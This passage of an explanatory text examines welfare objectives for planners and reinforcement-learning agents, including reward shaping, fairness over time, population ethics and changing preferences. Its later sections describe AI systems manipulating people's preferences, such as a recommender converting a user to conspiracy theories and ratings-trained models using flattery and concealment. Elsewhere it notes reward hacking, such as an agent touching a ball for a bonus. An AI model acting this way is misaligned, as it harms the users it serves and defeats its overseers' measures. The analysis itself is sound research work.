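Under survival, the worst-off policy eventually lifts everyone to a level where help is most effective and losses are smallest. The greedy policy settles on M people and helps them forever, while everyone else declines at the fastest rate. Under ruin, the worst-off policy spreads help so thinly that everyone declines. The greedy policy has the higher average because M people still prosper, but the people it does not help decline faster than anyone does under the worst-off policy. In the long run, the worst-off policy therefore has both the higher sum and the higher minimum under survival, but only the higher minimum under ruin.

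A deterministic version of the nurse's problem shows why the greedy policy starts ahead. Each village has a health index. When the index is at least 50, a visit raises it by 5 and a day without a visit lowers it by 1. Below 50, a visit raises it by 3 and a day without one lowers it by 2. Village 1 starts at 60 and village 2 at 38.

Visiting village 1 raises the total by 5 − 2 = 3 a day, and visiting village 2 raises it by 3 − 1 = 2, so the greedy policy always visits village 1. The worst-off policy visits village 2 for four days, which brings that village to 50. From then on both villages are healthy, and the total rises by 5 − 1 = 4 a day.

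| Days | Total gain, greedy | Total gain, worst-off |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 8 | 24 | 24 |
| 10 | 30 | 32 |
| 100 | 300 | 392 |

Another investment costs 1 a day for four days and returns 1 a day afterwards. With a discount factor of γ, it is worthwhile only if 2γ⁴ > 1, or γ is above about 0.84.

### How far the result extends

Wu and colleagues ran simulations that started from the incomes of 39,720 people in a US Census Bureau survey, condensed into 206 simulated individuals. Only the starting incomes came from data; the researchers generated the functions f and g themselves. The greedy policies were ahead at first, but the worst-off policies overtook them after a few hundred steps. If a step is a month, 300 steps is 25 years, so a pilot study of ordinary length would end while the greedy policies were still ahead.

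The survival condition is hard to meet when the planner can help only a few people. With 206 people and one intervention per step, the smallest benefit from an intervention must be more than 205 times the largest loss from going without one. If people could lose up to $100 a step, each intervention would have to add more than $20,500. Wu and colleagues do not settle what happens when neither the survival condition nor the ruin condition holds.

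Under survival, a policy that helps people at random has the same long-run growth rate as the policy that helps the worst-off, although it took longer to reach that rate in the simulations with one intervention per step. The result is therefore more an argument against permanently neglecting anyone than for prioritizing the worst-off.

Which policy does better in the long run also depends on how losses change with welfare. In further simulations, the policies tied when everyone lost the same amount without help, and the greedy policies did better when better-off people lost more. When f and g had different limits for different people, the worst-off policy still tended to start behind and finish ahead, provided the differences weren't too large.

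The model also lets welfare fall without limit. Suppose instead that the villages' health index can't go below 0. Under the greedy policy, village 2's index stops falling when it reaches 0 after 19 days, so the total then rises by 5 a day, faster than under the worst-off policy. This doesn't make neglecting village 2 any more acceptable, but the growth of the total no longer reflects the harm.

### Paying for each step's gain

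An agent rewarded for each step's change in total welfare follows the greedy policy if its discount factor γ is 0. With the same reward and γ above 0.84, the nurse's worst-off policy scores higher than the greedy one. The greedy policy's mistake comes from its short horizon, not from rewarding changes in welfare.

In fact, for any γ strictly between 0 and 1, paying for gains ranks policies exactly as paying for levels does. If U is total welfare before a step and U′ is total welfare after it, then

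U′ − U = (1 − γ) · U′ + [γU′ − U].

The first term is a fixed fraction of the current welfare level. If welfare grows more slowly than discounting shrinks it, the discounted sum of the bracketed terms telescopes to minus the starting level, which is the same for every policy.

This equivalence holds for the sum of everyone's welfare, but a planner who took the minimum of each day's gains would again face the Pareto failures of per-step welfare.

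### Moving long-run value into today's reward

The bracketed term is an example of potential-based reward shaping, a technique for making delayed rewards easier to learn from. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to each state, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the 1999 paper that introduced the technique, proves that this addition never changes which policies are optimal, and that any other added reward may do so in some MDPs. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it again and again instead of trying to win. If the bonus came from a potential, the agent would have to pay it back each time it left the ball.

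In the investment example with γ = 0.9, one more unit at every step is worth 10 from the first step on which it arrives. Let Φ be 10 once the planner has invested and 0 otherwise. The rewards become:

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Take everything now | 10 | 10 |
| Invest, first step | 8 | 8 + 0.9 × 10 = 17 |
| Invest, each later step | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 |

Each option's return is the same as before, but the first step's reward now includes all the value of investing, so even an agent that considers only its next reward would choose correctly.

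To choose this potential, the designer needed to know the long-run value of investing, and a designer who knows the value of every state has already solved the problem. Rougher potentials can still help. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* reports that potentials based on distance to a goal or on subgoals reached substantially reduced learning time.

Shaping can't correct a discount factor that is too low. With γ = 0.5, the same potential gives a reward of 13 for investing, but then a reward of −4 at each later step. The discounted total is 9, the same as without shaping, so taking 10 now is still better.

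If the process ends after a fixed number of steps, the guarantee holds only if the potential is zero at the end. Otherwise, a policy can gain by finishing in a state with a high potential. The guarantee can also fail when the potential depends on more than the state. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method for converting any extra reward into a potential that also depends on the action and the time, and a 2022 proof that this method can change the optimal policy after all.

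### Shaping one stakeholder's reward

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, the average potential of the starting state. With one reward function, the whole policy order therefore stays the same. If the designer shapes stakeholder i's reward separately, the new expected return is

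Jᵢ − E[Φ(s₀)],

where s₀ is the starting state. Like any constant added to one stakeholder's returns, this can change the ranking under the Nash product or the minimum, though not under a weighted sum.

Suppose village 1 starts with four patients on a waiting list. Only to speed up learning, an engineer adds a shaping reward for village 1, using a potential equal to minus the number of patients still waiting and set to zero when the ten days end. Without discounting, this adds exactly 4 to village 1's return under every policy. If the nurse spends m days in village 1 and the rest in village 2, the shaped returns are m + 4 and 10 − m. Both the Nash product and the minimum of these returns are highest at m = 3, where both returns are 7, so village 1 gets three days of care instead of the five it would get without shaping.

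The designer can fix this by using a potential that is zero in every starting state, which leaves the return of every trajectory unchanged. The designer could also combine the stakeholders' interests into one group reward first and shape only that reward. Neither fix works if the planner applies the welfare function to each step separately, because shaping moves rewards from one step to another.

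Skalse and colleagues also prove that people's noisy comparisons between complete trajectories, however many are collected, can't distinguish a reward from a shaped version whose potential is the same in every starting state. Comparisons between trajectory fragments could, because a person can compare a single step with an empty fragment. But this result holds only if people's errors follow an exact formula, so it is a weak basis for deciding where a village's zero point lies.

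### Aiming for a fair steady state

A planner can specify the condition that society should eventually reach, instead of adding up rewards over time. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (Rateike, Valera and Forré, 2023) proposes a method for this and illustrates it with bank loans. Each applicant belongs to one of two groups and has a credit score. The bank's decision and the applicant's repayment both affect the next score, so a lending policy determines how each group's distribution of scores changes over time.

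The planner looks for a stationary distribution, one that the policy leaves unchanged from step to step. The method has three parts:

1. Estimate from data how decisions and repayments change scores.
2. Define the target, for example equal distributions of scores in both groups, or the highest profit compatible with some fairness requirement.
3. Search for a fixed policy whose stationary distribution meets the target and which leads there from any starting point.

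Convergence from any starting point is guaranteed if people can get from any score to any other, possibly in several steps, and if scores don't move in a fixed cycle. The first condition excludes traps, such as a rule that nobody who defaults can ever borrow again.

Suppose scores are either low or high. If a fraction p of people with low scores move up at each step and a fraction q of those with high scores move down, the long-run share with high scores is p/(p + q). If group A has p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, its share is 67%. If group B has the same q but p = 0.1, its share is 50%. A lending policy that raises group B's p to 0.2 would eventually equalise the two shares, however unequal they are at the start.

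Convergence may take a long time. With p = 0.02 and q = 0.01, the long-run share is again 67%, but the distance from it halves only every 23 steps, compared with about every two steps for p = 0.2 and q = 0.1. These policies score equally well under the target, as they do under average reward. Rateike and colleagues therefore also examine how each group's distribution changes before it converges, which a planner needs to know before choosing a policy.

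Their approach requires a model of how scores change that stays accurate until convergence. Many reinforcement learning methods would require the planner to deploy a series of trial policies on real borrowers, but theirs doesn't.

### When many agents learn at once

A planner who influences other decision-makers, instead of acting directly, has further ways to miss the welfare target. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, study players who can pay a cost c to give someone else a larger benefit b, and who tend to copy players with higher payoffs. An institution spends θ on each cooperator, which raises that player's payoff by aθ. Welfare is everyone's total payoff minus the institution's spending, so each cooperator adds

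b − c − (1 − a)θ.

With b = 2, c = 1 and a = 0.8, this equals 1 − 0.2θ. Raising θ always makes cooperation more common, but once θ is above 5, every additional cooperator lowers welfare. An institution that measured only the amount of cooperation would not notice this loss. Punishment is usually worse, because the institution pays to reduce someone else's payoff, and the best amount of punishment is often zero.

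Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the best reward is either zero or close to the value at which cooperating and defecting have equal payoffs, about 1.28 in this example with 100 players. This result depends on their odd time horizon, which counts welfare only while the population contains both cooperators and defectors. Equal payoffs make that period last longest. When players respond very strongly to payoffs, a reward slightly above 1.28 leads nearly everyone to cooperate in the long run, but measured welfare falls by about 40% because the population becomes uniform sooner. A planner who cares about lasting welfare should choose the slightly higher reward.

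Even giving every agent the group's total reward doesn't guarantee a good outcome. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca et al., 2026) uses a simulated economy in which companies can spend capital on limiting climate change and investors choose which companies to fund. This spending reduces everyone's risk of damaging events over a simulated century. The researchers made it 70 times as effective as in the original simulation, so that it would benefit the group even when it didn't benefit the company that paid for it.

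They then trained agents with standard algorithms on the sum of everyone's rewards, while increasing the number of agents and keeping the total starting capital fixed. With more than two companies and two investors, these agents no longer found the policies that maximise total wealth. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment, which adjusts each agent's learning according to how its actions affect the others, still found good policies with up to ten companies and ten investors.

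Duque and colleagues suggest that agents trained on the sum of all agents' rewards struggle to tell which agent caused a change in that sum. If each agent's reward fluctuates independently by a similar amount, the variance of the sum grows in proportion to the number of agents, while the effect of one agent's action stays the same. Eight agents would then need about eight times as much experience as one agent to detect an effect of a given size.

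The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly. In the paper's main comparison, all companies trained with Advantage Alignment shared one set of network parameters and all investors shared another, while the agents trained with the standard algorithm didn't share parameters. If the runs with summed rewards also differed this way, parameter sharing could account for some of Advantage Alignment's better results. Either way, the summed reward expressed the planner's objective correctly, and the failure was in learning.

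## Populations and preferences that change over time

The methods so far assume a fixed list of stakeholders, but a planner's actions often change the list. A nurse can keep patients alive, rising rents can drive people out of a city, and an online service can gain or lose users. The planner then has to compare groups of different sizes, and a criterion that works well for a fixed group can reward the planner for losing a member.

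### Total, average and critical-level rewards

Three criteria dominate the literature. Suppose N people are present at some step with welfare u₁, …, u_N, where zero stands for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. The step's reward can be

- the total, u₁ + … + u_N;
- the average, which is the total divided by N;
- the critical-level sum, (u₁ − c) + … + (u_N − c), for some fixed level c.

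With two people at 10 and 2, the departure of the second changes the scores as follows:

| Criterion | Both present | Second person gone |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 12 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 10 |
| Critical level, c = 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Critical level, c = 3 | 6 | 7 |

A planner that maximizes total welfare gains by keeping or adding anyone whose welfare is above zero, and one that maximizes the critical-level sum gains by keeping or adding anyone above the critical level c. A planner that maximizes average welfare gains by losing anyone below the current average. Suppose two people have welfare 10 and 2. The planner can bring the average to 10 either by raising the second person's welfare to 10 or, usually more easily, by letting that person leave.

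For a fixed group, total and average welfare rank all policies the same way. An engineer can therefore divide by the number of people, N, to keep rewards in a convenient range without affecting the ranking. If people can leave, however, dividing by N can change the ranking.

### The standard objections

Derek Parfit objected that if we maximize total welfare, enough people with lives barely worth living always outweigh a smaller group with excellent lives. For example, ten people at welfare 10 score 100, while 1,001 people at 0.1 score 100.1. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. A positive critical level avoids it because each life below that level lowers the score.

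The average and a positive critical level have a different problem, the sadistic conclusion: they can rank adding people who suffer above adding people with good lives. Start with one person at 10:

| Change | Total | Average | Critical level, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add five people at 2 | 20 | 3.33 | 2 |
| Add one person at −1 | 9 | 4.5 | 3 |

Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, show that a more sophisticated formula is unlikely to avoid both the repugnant and sadistic conclusions. They study a broad family that includes all three criteria and compromises that behave like the total for small populations and like the average for large ones. If inequality within a group matters less and less as the rest of the population grows, every member of the family that avoids the repugnant conclusion implies the sadistic one.

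The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sets out a serious argument for accepting the repugnant conclusion, as some philosophers do. Adding ten people at welfare 4, whose lives are worth living, to a population of ten at 10 doesn't seem to make things worse. Replacing the result with twenty people at 7.1 makes welfare more equal and slightly higher on average. If each step is acceptable, twenty people at 7.1 are better than ten at 10, and repeating the steps leads to an enormous population with lives barely worth living. A planner with a critical level of 5 rejects the first step, which means treating the addition of ten worthwhile lives as making the world worse.

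### Whole lives and single days

Population ethics usually applies these formulas to welfare over a whole life, whereas an MDP assigns reward at each step. The difference matters most when people can die. Suppose someone would live ten more days at a welfare of 2 a day. With a daily critical level of 3, each of those days adds −1 to the planner's total reward, so the total is higher if the person dies.

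A critical level for whole lives removes this incentive. The planner can subtract C once, when a person arrives, and then add that person's full welfare every day. If C is 15, the ten-day life scores 20 − 15 = 5, and a life that ends after one day scores 2 − 15 = −13. Even if C is 30, which makes the ten-day life's score negative, ending it early lowers the score further. The reward is still Markovian if the state records who has just arrived.

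Averaging over everyone who has ever lived also stops rewarding death, because an early death lowers the total and leaves the number of lives unchanged. But as the philosopher Thomas Hurka shows in *Average Utilitarianisms*, it implies that humanity ought to stop having children if past lives averaged 100,000 units of happiness and all future ones would contain 90,000, even though those children would be extremely happy.

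Hurka has also replied to the objection about killing, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Killing and Average Utility* (2010). He argues that a principle for comparing populations is never the whole of morality, and that other principles forbid killing people to improve the score. This is a reasonable answer for a human decision-maker, but in an MDP it means prohibiting certain actions. Changing what the reward counts is safer, because an agent that can't kill anyone may still collect the reward by neglecting people until they die or leave.

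Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, start from the condition that a choice now shouldn't depend on how well off the dead were. Averaging over all lives violates this, as Hurka's example shows. From this and other conditions, they derive critical-level rules applied to lifetime utilities, which may first be transformed to give priority to the worse-off. Their framework also rules out discounting later lives, which a planner does automatically by setting γ below 1.

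The three economists later allowed discounting and asked when evaluations of separate periods can agree with a single ranking of whole histories. In *Intertemporally Consistent Population Ethics* (2002), they prove that only principles that lead to the repugnant conclusion allow this. The penalty on arrival doesn't seem to conflict with their result, because its daily rewards aren't evaluations of single days. For example, a newborn's first day gets a low reward however well it goes.

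### Averaging over days or over people

A planner who has chosen to use average welfare must still decide what to average over. Suppose one person is present on day 1 with a welfare of 10, and nine people are present on day 2, each with a welfare of 0. The daily averages are 10 and 0, and their mean is 5. The average over all ten person-days is 1.

If each day's reward is the average welfare of the people present, each person's welfare counts for less on days with more people. One unit of welfare for the lone person on day 1 adds as much reward as nine units on day 2, so a planner maximizing total reward should concentrate its efforts on days with few people.

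Grill (2023), in *Sum of Averages an Egyptologyproof Average View*, defends a philosophical relative of this criterion, which groups lives by when they start, averages lifetime welfare within each group and adds the averages. The reply *Egyptians Aliens and Okies Against the Sum of Averages* points out that such a sum can rise when every single person becomes worse off. A nurse who decides when to see three patients could face the same problem:

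| Schedule | Welfare of patients seen on day 1 | Welfare of patients seen on day 2 | Sum of daily averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 and 6 | 2 | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| Second | 9 | 5 and 1 | 9 + 3 = 12 |

Each patient loses one unit under the second schedule, but the score rises because the middle patient moves from a day when they lower the average to a day when they raise it. Averaging over all three patients gives 6 for the first schedule and 5 for the second, which correctly ranks the first higher.

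Average welfare per person-day is harder to write as a reward. The objective is W/N, where W is expected total welfare and N is the expected number of person-days. As with village 2's share of care, no fixed reward ranks all policies by this ratio.

A fixed reward can still identify the best policy. Let a* be the highest ratio that any policy achieves. Every policy then satisfies

W − a*N ≤ 0,

and only the best ones reach zero. Paying each person's welfare minus a* at every step therefore makes exactly those policies optimal. This is a critical-level reward with c = a*. The planner doesn't know a* at the outset but can guess it, solve the problem, replace the guess with the ratio achieved and repeat.

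*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) reaches a similar result for people the planner can't affect. Adding someone with welfare u to a population of N people who average z changes the average by (u − z)/(N + 1). When the unaffected population is large enough, average welfare therefore ranks options the same way as a critical-level sum with critical level z, wherever that sum ranks one option strictly above another.

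### Rates for groups

Measures of fairness between groups often take the form of a ratio, such as loans approved per application. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, show how comparing such ratios step by step can hide a large bias. A bank deals with two groups over two days:

| | Blue group | Red group |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0 of 1 approved | 0 of 100 approved |
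| Day 2 | 100 of 100 approved | 1 of 1 approved |
| Both days | 100 of 101 | 1 of 101 |

The groups have equal approval rates on each day, so any measure that adds up the daily gaps shows no bias. Over both days, the bank approved 99% of blue applicants and 1% of red ones. If it had approved one red applicant on day 1 instead of day 2, the overall rates would be the same, but the daily measures would show a large bias. An agent trained on the daily gaps would learn to approve red applicants on days when few of them apply.

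The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes a class of measures that accumulate fairness step by step. Xu and colleagues replace them with the long-term benefit rate, a group's expected total "supply" (here, approvals) divided by its expected total "demand" (applications). A policy's bias is the gap between the highest and lowest rates, and the bank maximises profit minus a penalty proportional to the squared bias.

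This penalty isn't a sum of rewards, but its gradient can be calculated from ordinary ones. If a group has total supply S and total demand D, a small change in the policy changes its rate by

(change in S − (S/D) · change in D) / D.

Training can therefore raise the approval rate by adding 1 to the reward for each approval and subtracting the current rate for each application. The weights change as the policy changes, as in the methods for nonlinear welfare of expected returns. Across several simulated environments, the resulting algorithm kept rewards high and had the lowest bias of the methods that Xu and colleagues compared.

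The definition itself has two weaknesses. Because the rates use expected totals, a bank that tossed one coin to decide which group to approve would have no measured bias, like the nurse who tosses one coin for the whole posting. The bank could also raise the red group's rate by discouraging red applicants, just as a policy can raise the average by losing people.

### A growing user base

In *Batched Bandits with Crowd Externalities*, Laroche, Safsafi and colleagues (2021) describe a "populated MDP", a model whose state is the number of users. At each step, the planner chooses one of several options for each user. Each choice produces a reward and some number of users for the next step, up to a known maximum. The step's total reward is the sum of the rewards from all users present.

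In their example, a service makes money by showing advertisements but drives users away, while showing none loses money but attracts users. Suppose each user who sees an advertisement earns the service 2 and leads to an average of 0.8 users at the next step, while each user who sees none costs it 1 and leads to 1.3. Showing advertisements to 60% of users keeps the number of users constant and earns 0.8 per user. If the discount factor is close enough to 1, the best policy is to show no advertisements until the service reaches its maximum size, then show them to 60% of users.

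If going without advertisements meant a loss of 4, the steady mix would lose 0.4 per user. The best policy would then be to show advertisements to everyone and let the number of users fall. If every option had a negative reward, the planner would do best to drive the users away with the smallest possible total loss.

The rewards here are the company's profits, but the same arithmetic applies to a planner who adds up users' welfare. Subtracting 3 from every reward in the first example makes both options negative, so the best policy changes from growing the crowd to shrinking it. In effect, the subtraction introduces a critical level of 3. With a fixed population, it would not change the best policy. Fitting a reward model to people's comparisons does not determine this constant, so a planner can't use the model to decide whether more users would be a good thing.

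### When preferences change

Preferences can also change while the population stays the same. Parkes and Procaccia, in *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences*, model this with a "social choice MDP". Each state lists everyone's current ranking of the alternatives, and each action selects one alternative. Each person's ranking then changes at random, with probabilities that depend on the old ranking and the selected alternative. Their main example is MoveOn, an online campaign group whose members' priorities shift after each campaign.

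In this model, a policy that assigns an alternative to every state is a voting rule, so the axioms of voting theory become constraints on policies. Some axioms restrict the choice in each state separately. Pareto optimality, for instance, forbids selecting y whenever everyone ranks x above y. The planner can enforce it by giving the forbidden choices a prohibitively low reward.

The number of states is a bigger obstacle. With three alternatives and ten members, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, ways to assign a ranking to each member. If all members change their minds with the same probabilities and the reward doesn't depend on which member holds which ranking, only the number of members with each ranking matters, which leaves 3,003 states.

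Parkes and Procaccia let the designer choose the reward, which could even favour the designer's own preferred campaign. Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, instead give each person numerical utilities and apply four axioms to the reward:

- If everyone gets more utility from x than from y, x has the higher reward.
- The comparison of x and y depends only on people's utilities for x and y.
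- Multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number, or adding a separate constant to each person's, leaves the ranking of alternatives unchanged.
- Names don't matter.

A reward that satisfies these axioms must rank the alternatives by the sum of utilities, for any given set of utilities. Kulkarni and Neth conclude that the reward is some increasing function of that sum, the same function in every state. Their axioms don't support this conclusion, because each one concerns only the ranking of alternatives within one state. A reward equal to the sum of utilities, plus 100 in states where everyone likes films, would also satisfy all four axioms. An agent that maximised the long-run total of this reward would try to make everyone like films.

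The choice of function also affects how a planner ranks outcomes over time. A planner who adds daily totals prefers 3 and 3 over two days to 5 and 0 (6 against 5), but one who cubes each total before adding prefers 5 and 0 (125 against 54).

### Why Pareto fails step by step

Parkes and Procaccia say MoveOn's members would be outraged if they all preferred one campaign and the organisation chose another. Kulkarni and Neth reply that the less popular choice may lead to a much better future.

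Suppose a village hall offers either a film or a music lesson on each of two evenings. A film gives each person a utility of 2. A lesson gives 1 to a beginner and 5 to anyone who has already had a lesson. Two films are worth 4 to each person and two lessons are worth 6, but on the first evening everyone prefers the film, so a Pareto condition applied at each step rules out the better plan.

Kulkarni and Neth accept that the condition may suit a sequence of votes, where members are entitled to decide each question themselves. They reject it for a planner who maximises long-run welfare. Their reasoning is convincing for music lessons, but the calculation would be the same if the hall offered gambling that people found boring at first and craved after one evening.

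### Raising welfare by changing wants

A planner who can change preferences has a second way to raise measured welfare. Suppose the nurse spends the first day persuading village 2 that it doesn't need her, and the other nine days in village 1. After the first day, village 2 is content without visits and receives a reward of 1 a day. Both villages have returns of 9, judged by the preferences each has at the time. The sum rises from 10 to 18, the minimum from 5 to 9 and the Nash product from 25 to 81. None of these criteria protects village 2, because the manipulation changes the rewards they take as input.

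*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies this problem for one person at a time. Its "dynamic reward MDP" adds the person's cognitive state, θ, to an ordinary MDP. Each θ has its own reward function, which can evaluate any step, including steps when the person was in a different state.

In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He objects at first, so the first exposure scores −100, but it makes him a believer who values each later exposure at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, converting him gives a higher total from the third step onwards, reaching 800 after ten steps. Recommender systems that learn from clicks have much the same objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

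Adding θ to the state makes this reward Markovian but doesn't settle which of Bob's preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for deciding this. The table applies each to the village hall, assuming that doing nothing means a film every evening and that nobody would otherwise take up music.

| Standard | Preferences that judge each step | Verdict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
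| Current | Those held at that step | Music | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | Those held at the end | Music | Ignores objections people had beforehand |
| Initial | Those held at the start | Film | Locks in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those people would have had without the system | Film | Gives no credit for improving on that course |
| Constrained current | Current ones, but the system may not alter how they develop | Film | Often permits only inaction |
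| Myopic | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Film | Still allows influence that pays at once |
| Privileged | One set that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Someone must decide which set is right |
| Unanimous (ParetoUD) | All sets that people could come to have | Film | Often permits only inaction |

If the lesson were gambling, every verdict based on these numbers would be the same. Carroll and colleagues note more generally that changing the story in an example can reverse people's judgement of it, even when the model stays the same. The model's formal structure may therefore not be enough to determine which influence is acceptable.

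### Initial, current and final selves

Judging everything by initial preferences removes the reward for persuading village 2, but it gives the first self much the same authority that fixed weights give the first generation. It also doesn't always prevent influence. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial preferences pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though he would then rate each step of that life at −10.

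Judging a system by people's final preferences is appealing because people often understand an experience better afterwards. But the system can then ignore every earlier objection if it can make the person satisfied by the end. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the usual way of training language models on human ratings, where people rate a response after reading it. Flattery and concealment can both raise such a rating.

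Changing the planning horizon isn't a general remedy. A short horizon removes the incentive to convert Bob, and Carroll and colleagues prove, for a class of simple cases, that a long enough horizon makes influence optimal whenever it raises the long-run average of current rewards. But clickbait brings immediate reward and later loses the site its users' trust, so only a system that plans ahead will avoid it.

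The unanimous standard is the most cautious. It requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person could come to have, and no other policy may Pareto-dominate it. For Bob, only inaction qualifies. The standard is more useful in the nurse's case if inaction means no nurse. It rules out persuading village 2 and then serving village 1, because that is worse for village 1 than being served from the first day and no better for village 2, before or after persuasion. But it permits both alternating between the villages and never visiting village 2, so the planner still needs a welfare function to choose between them.

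Later work has mostly strengthened the case against treating preferences as fixed, but it hasn't settled which later preferences to trust. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) finds a shared view that systems should respond to gradual changes in norms and expectations. Taken alone, this view favours current preferences, which creates the same incentive that led to Bob's conversion. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction partly creates preferences, so we can't tell from the satisfaction of expressed preferences whether a system respected people's agency or shaped what they want.

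People also change their minds for different reasons. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studied moral judgements over time and found that some participants came to rely on fewer considerations. These participants could have settled on a view or lost interest, and a planner who always follows the latest answers would treat both cases the same way.

Carroll and colleagues suggest letting each person's reward function score changes in that person's preferences. The villagers could then welcome the music lesson and object to the gambling, even though the evenings score the same. People in Village 2 could also refuse to let the nurse talk them out of wanting visits. The planner would have to give weight to what people said before the change, since people who have been persuaded usually approve afterwards.
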